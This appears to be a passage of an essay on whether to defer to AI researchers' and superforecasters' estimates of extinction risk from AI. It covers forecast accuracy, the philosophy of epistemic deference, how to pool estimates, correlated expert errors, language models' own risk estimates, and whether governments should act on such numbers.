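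On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His guidance means the proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's wording. The forecast still looks much too late, because it would be surprising if AI took another 24 years to do this without human help.

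Other forecasters did better, though their questions were different. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof meets the looser of those two conditions 14 years before 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Their median forecast was December 2035, and they gave about a one in four chance that it would happen before 2030.

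The 2023 ESPAI covered 39 tasks, so judging it by one famous theorem, or whichever result is most spectacular, will make the forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress. The XPT gives a broader test. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

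Accuracy so far is therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, or the reverse. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on some questions. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

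Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. A forecaster's probability of extinction from advanced AI by 2100 is the probability that advanced AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that it causes extinction if it arrives. If a superforecaster who says 0.38% already thought advanced AI 90% likely this century, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise her estimate only to 0.42% (0.38/0.9). To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would also have to think extinction about seven times as likely if advanced AI arrives.

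Newer work from the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who expect faster AI progress don't always expect more danger. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AI does so this century, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. So superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts do, although superforecasters in the XPT gave the lowest estimate of extinction risk. The two panels may not contain the same people, and superforecasters may have become more worried since 2022, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

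Speed can still affect the second probability, because faster progress gives people less time to learn how to control AI and governments less time to react. Someone whose low estimate depended on having several decades to prepare should raise it. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be fairly easy to control has much less reason to, and the resolved questions about mathematics and benchmarks don't show which of them is right.

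## How far to defer to the experts

The third step of the argument, which Grace and Young left unstated, is that the reader should believe this because the best judges do. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone should defer in this way, and even a very strong defence of deference doesn't lead to a probability of 5%.

### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally capable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges with the same evidence, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who hasn't seen the tree would do best to split the difference at 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since Adam's judgment isn't more reliable just because it is his. When one of the two people is an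 expert, the expert's view should get far more weight. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who can see the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) argues for a similar view in a different way. If a woman considered a friend her equal as a judge but kept her own opinion whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that the friend had made most of the mistakes and must be the worse judge, although she had observed only that they disagreed. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that an equal's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. He calls an adviser to whom one defers completely a "guru". Even with a guru, one should believe what she would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence.

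The ESPAI respondents gave their answers in October 2023, and a reader in late 2026 has seen three more years of AI progress. Deferring to the respondents therefore means estimating what they would say now. They would presumably expect advanced AI sooner, but it's harder to say whether they would think it more dangerous.

Lewis also has a good question for people who dismiss experts, "How are you better?" Most readers have no better forecasting record than the experts and know less about AI, so Grace and Young's counterargument gives them no reason to prefer their own estimate. But it does undermine the comparison with the atomic clock. If everyone's forecasts are imprecise, it makes sense to consult several.

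As a rule of thumb, Lewis recommends finding the plausible experts on a question and believing whatever they converge on, or having "little confidence in any answer" if they don't converge. They don't converge on AI, where the medians run from 0.38% among superforecasters to 25% among people at a summit of AI safety leaders, so his rule leaves the reader with a wide range. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives similar advice in *Knowing Our Limits*, a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He argues that amateurs are poor judges of which side in an expert dispute is more reliable, and should usually become less confident when experts disagree.

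### The case for judging the reasons oneself

The philosopher Weatherson opposes giving the opinion of someone equally well placed to judge as much weight as one's own. He points out that if he still disagrees with a friend after examining her reasons, he must have found them inadequate, yet the policy requires him to become undecided anyway. Likewise, if a reader thinks the case for AI risk has a gap, learning that many researchers accept the conclusion doesn't fill it.

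Lewis would reply that the experts have probably noticed the hole. His example is a student who learns in an introductory economics course why a minimum wage must be harmful, and then discovers that economists are divided on the question, even though they presumably know the introductory argument.

This reply is weaker for AI risk, because many of the experts have never studied the arguments. Most of the experts in Severin Field's survey hadn't heard of instrumental convergence. A reader who has spent a few weeks on the arguments may know them better than the typical ESPAI respondent does, while knowing far less about how AI systems work. It would be odd for her to ignore either the respondents' views or her own reading.

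Another problem with Lewis's position is that by his own rule he should give it up, since he admits that few philosophers who study disagreement hold a view as strong as his. He responds by exempting the rule from itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

A more practical worry is that if everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis suggests people keep two credences: one "by my lights", from their own reading of the evidence, and one "all things considered", after allowing for what others think. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues against the consensus in his research but thinks a dictator should implement the consensus policy, even if the dictator were Sumner himself. This distinction largely answers the complaint on LessWrong that expert opinion doesn't help anyone find a solution. An AI safety researcher needs her own model to decide what to work on, but a voter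 can decide whether the problem deserves any attention without one.

### Combining 5% and 0.38%

A reader who wants one number has to choose a way to combine the groups' estimates. The simple average of the ESPAI's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 2.7%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526, and 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, or 0.0038. The square root of their product is odds of 0.0142, which is a probability of 1.4%.

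The simple average suits someone who thinks that one group is right but has no idea which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 0.38%, the overall chance of disaster is 2.7%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are estimating the same figure and tend to overestimate or underestimate it by some factor. It is far more sensitive to very low answers. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundredth of their actual answer, the simple average would still be 2.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%. If one group said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other group said. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum post that pools estimates of the risk, defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there is a reasonable case for simple averages.

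Neither method is right when people have different evidence. Lewis borrows a puzzle from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed, two people each see a different one, and each has to say how likely it is that both are heads. Both coins are heads, so both people say 50%, and any average of their answers is also 50%. But someone who saw tails would have said 0%, so each person can now work out that the other saw heads and that the correct answer is 100%. If AI researchers and superforecasters know different things, the best combined estimate could also lie outside the range between their estimates.

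The two groups also answered different questions. The ESPAI figure includes disempowerment and has no time limit, while the superforecasters' figure is for extinction by 2100. So part of the gap may not reflect disagreement, and 2.7% and 1.4% are best treated as illustrations of how much the method matters.

Both calculations give the groups equal weight. Weighting them by headcount instead, with 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question and 88 superforecasters, would put the simple average at 4.7%. Weighting by headcount makes sense only if each extra researcher adds new information.

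### How many opinions 2,778 answers are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of similar people provides. If *n* people answer and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. The reasoning is short. Suppose each person's error has variance *v*. The error of the group's average then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of *m* independent people would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

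The correlation between people's errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated, so that everyone counts in full, and 1 if everybody makes the same error, so that the whole group counts as one person. For the 2023 ESPAI, with 2,778 respondents, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the survey to about 10 independent opinions (2,778/278.7). More respondents would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 10. At the same correlation, the 738 people who took the 2022 survey were equivalent to 9.9 independent opinions.

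Nobody knows the value of *r*, since measuring people's errors requires knowing the right answer. At 0.01 the survey would be equivalent to about 97 independent opinions, and at 0.5 to only two. But the errors are almost certainly correlated. Researchers read many of the same papers, and the survey's wording seems to shift their answers in the same direction, as when a question about losing control of AI doubled the median.

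The formula applies when the survey is used as evidence about the risk itself. Its 2,778 answers are still a large sample for learning what AI researchers think.

Deference makes the correlation worse. In an extension of Lewis's example, Beatrice defers to Adam and moves from 40% to 60%. Charlie, whose own estimate is also 40%, then averages all three stated views and gets 60%. He would have got 53% if Beatrice had reported her original estimate, but instead he counts Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. Lewis therefore thinks people should usually publish the credence they reach before deferring to others. The ESPAI asks "What probability do you put on" each outcome, so respondents could give either that credence or one adjusted for other people's views. Some may also have seen earlier results, because the invitation linked to past surveys, though AI Impacts notes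 that the linked pages don't emphasize extinction.

Language models' answers are an example of repeated opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the ESPAI's general extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

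This agreement is not equivalent to agreement among 241 new experts. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models, and warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Three chatbots that each answer "about 10%" are probably drawing on much the same body of writing.

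The models' median estimate was twice the ESPAI's headline figure, so they weren't just repeating it. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. The results don't show that capable models are beginning to understand their own abilities, a possibility Kauk considers. A better test would be to train a model without the published estimates and then ask it the same question.

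### Counting the same reasons twice

Readers who have already weighed the other nine arguments on the list can make a similar mistake on their own. For them, expert opinion is mostly a check on their judgement. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 1%, studies the arguments and moves to 5%. She then learns that the median AI researcher also says 5%. If the same arguments persuaded the researchers, she has no reason to go higher. Their agreement suggests she read the arguments sensibly, so she should be more confident in her 5%. If the arguments had taken her to 30%, the researchers' answer would be a reason to come down, and if she had stayed at 0.1%, it would be a reason to go up.

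The experts seem to find at least some of the arguments persuasive. Grace and colleagues showed ESPAI respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today. It's hard to tell how much such arguments influenced the probabilities they gave. If the influence was small, a reader who counts both the arguments and the experts' opinion as evidence is doing less double counting, but it's then unclear what the experts based their probabilities on.

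Expert opinion can also lower people's estimates, as a poll of the American public illustrates. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), Grace describes asking people for their probability of extinction or substantial disempowerment from AI, showing them one argument, and asking again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising the number, which interested Grace because people constantly use it in public to justify concern. A commenter suggested this was because participants learned that experts say about 5%, and many had started higher. (Across the polls, the median starting answer was 11% and the mean 24%.) If that's right, they were deferring sensibly. However, Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy", and a dummy argument that AI would contribute to music production performed much like the real ones, so the result is weak evidence.

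The argument was also poorly received on LessWrong. One critic replied to Grace and Young that AI experts had mostly dismissed the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever humans can), and that small changes in wording moved their forecasts by 20 years. Another said that machine learning experts know how to engineer systems, which is a different skill from predicting future scientific insights. These are good reasons not to expect the respondents' forecasts to be highly accurate.

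The median estimates of the risk in the 2016 and 2019 surveys were 5% and 2%, which aren't near zero, though public dismissals may have been common in those years. The objection that one could have cited near-consensus against the risk five years earlier is therefore weaker than it looks.

A commenter who was surprised by the argument's low ranking replied that experts' agreement that AI is quite risky is important evidence because they might not have agreed, especially when they come from outside one's own circle. This reasoning is sound, because an opinion is informative when it could have gone the other way, and people outside the circle are less likely to be repeating what the reader's friends think. But the experts' answers range from 0% to 70%, so "agree" is too strong a word.

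### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should give these estimates no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough has ever happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids because physics connects the many small impacts on record with the rare huge ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, which a sceptic could accept if the forecaster had a good track record.

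Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, using a standard scoring rule, that the first forecaster is better. The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two to differ. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts about catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds.

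They also think the estimates are probably too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined numbers.

Much of their case is about political legitimacy. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government acting on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts. So a person could accept everything they say about policy and still let the surveys influence what she believes.

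In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace responds to the complaint that experts have no valid basis for such predictions by giving two reasons to listen to their guesses anyway. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. People have often assumed that none are, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, every AI policy is implicitly a bet on the future. Even a government that leaves AI unregulated is guessing about the size of the harms and benefits. Where there are no trustworthy models, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

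Her first reason is hard to dispute, because it depends only on an accurate report of what researchers think. In her second, she is right that governments can't avoid guessing, but that doesn't show that this guess is a good one. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says a dedicated analysis of the issues is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, since neither wants a government to plug 5% into a formula. They differ more over what to do without a reliable number. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that, given the uncertainty, policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently call restrictions on AI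 development "likely to increase" existential risk, which is itself a prediction about an unprecedented event. The reply is a good one, because an estimate of 0.01% is as hard to justify as an estimate of 5%.

### What the respondents wanted done

Someone who defers to the ESPAI respondents about the size of the risk might also consider their views on how to respond to it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, so a respondent who worried only about biased or unreliable software could have agreed.

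No such majority favored slowing down. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. More than half of those asked also attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. These answers are compatible with a median of 5%, because someone can think a small chance of disaster justifies more research, expect faster progress to do a great deal of good, and consider most public fears misinformed. Citing the 5% as the experts' case for a pause therefore attributes to them a policy that most of them didn't choose.

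AI researchers' views on policy deserve less deference than their probability estimates. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of British guidelines on alcohol, which weigh health against pleasure. Doctors know how much drinking shortens a life, but they have no special knowledge of how much a particular person should value a drink. Likewise, AI researchers know more than most people about what AI can do, but that doesn't make them authorities on how much danger everyone else should accept for its benefits.
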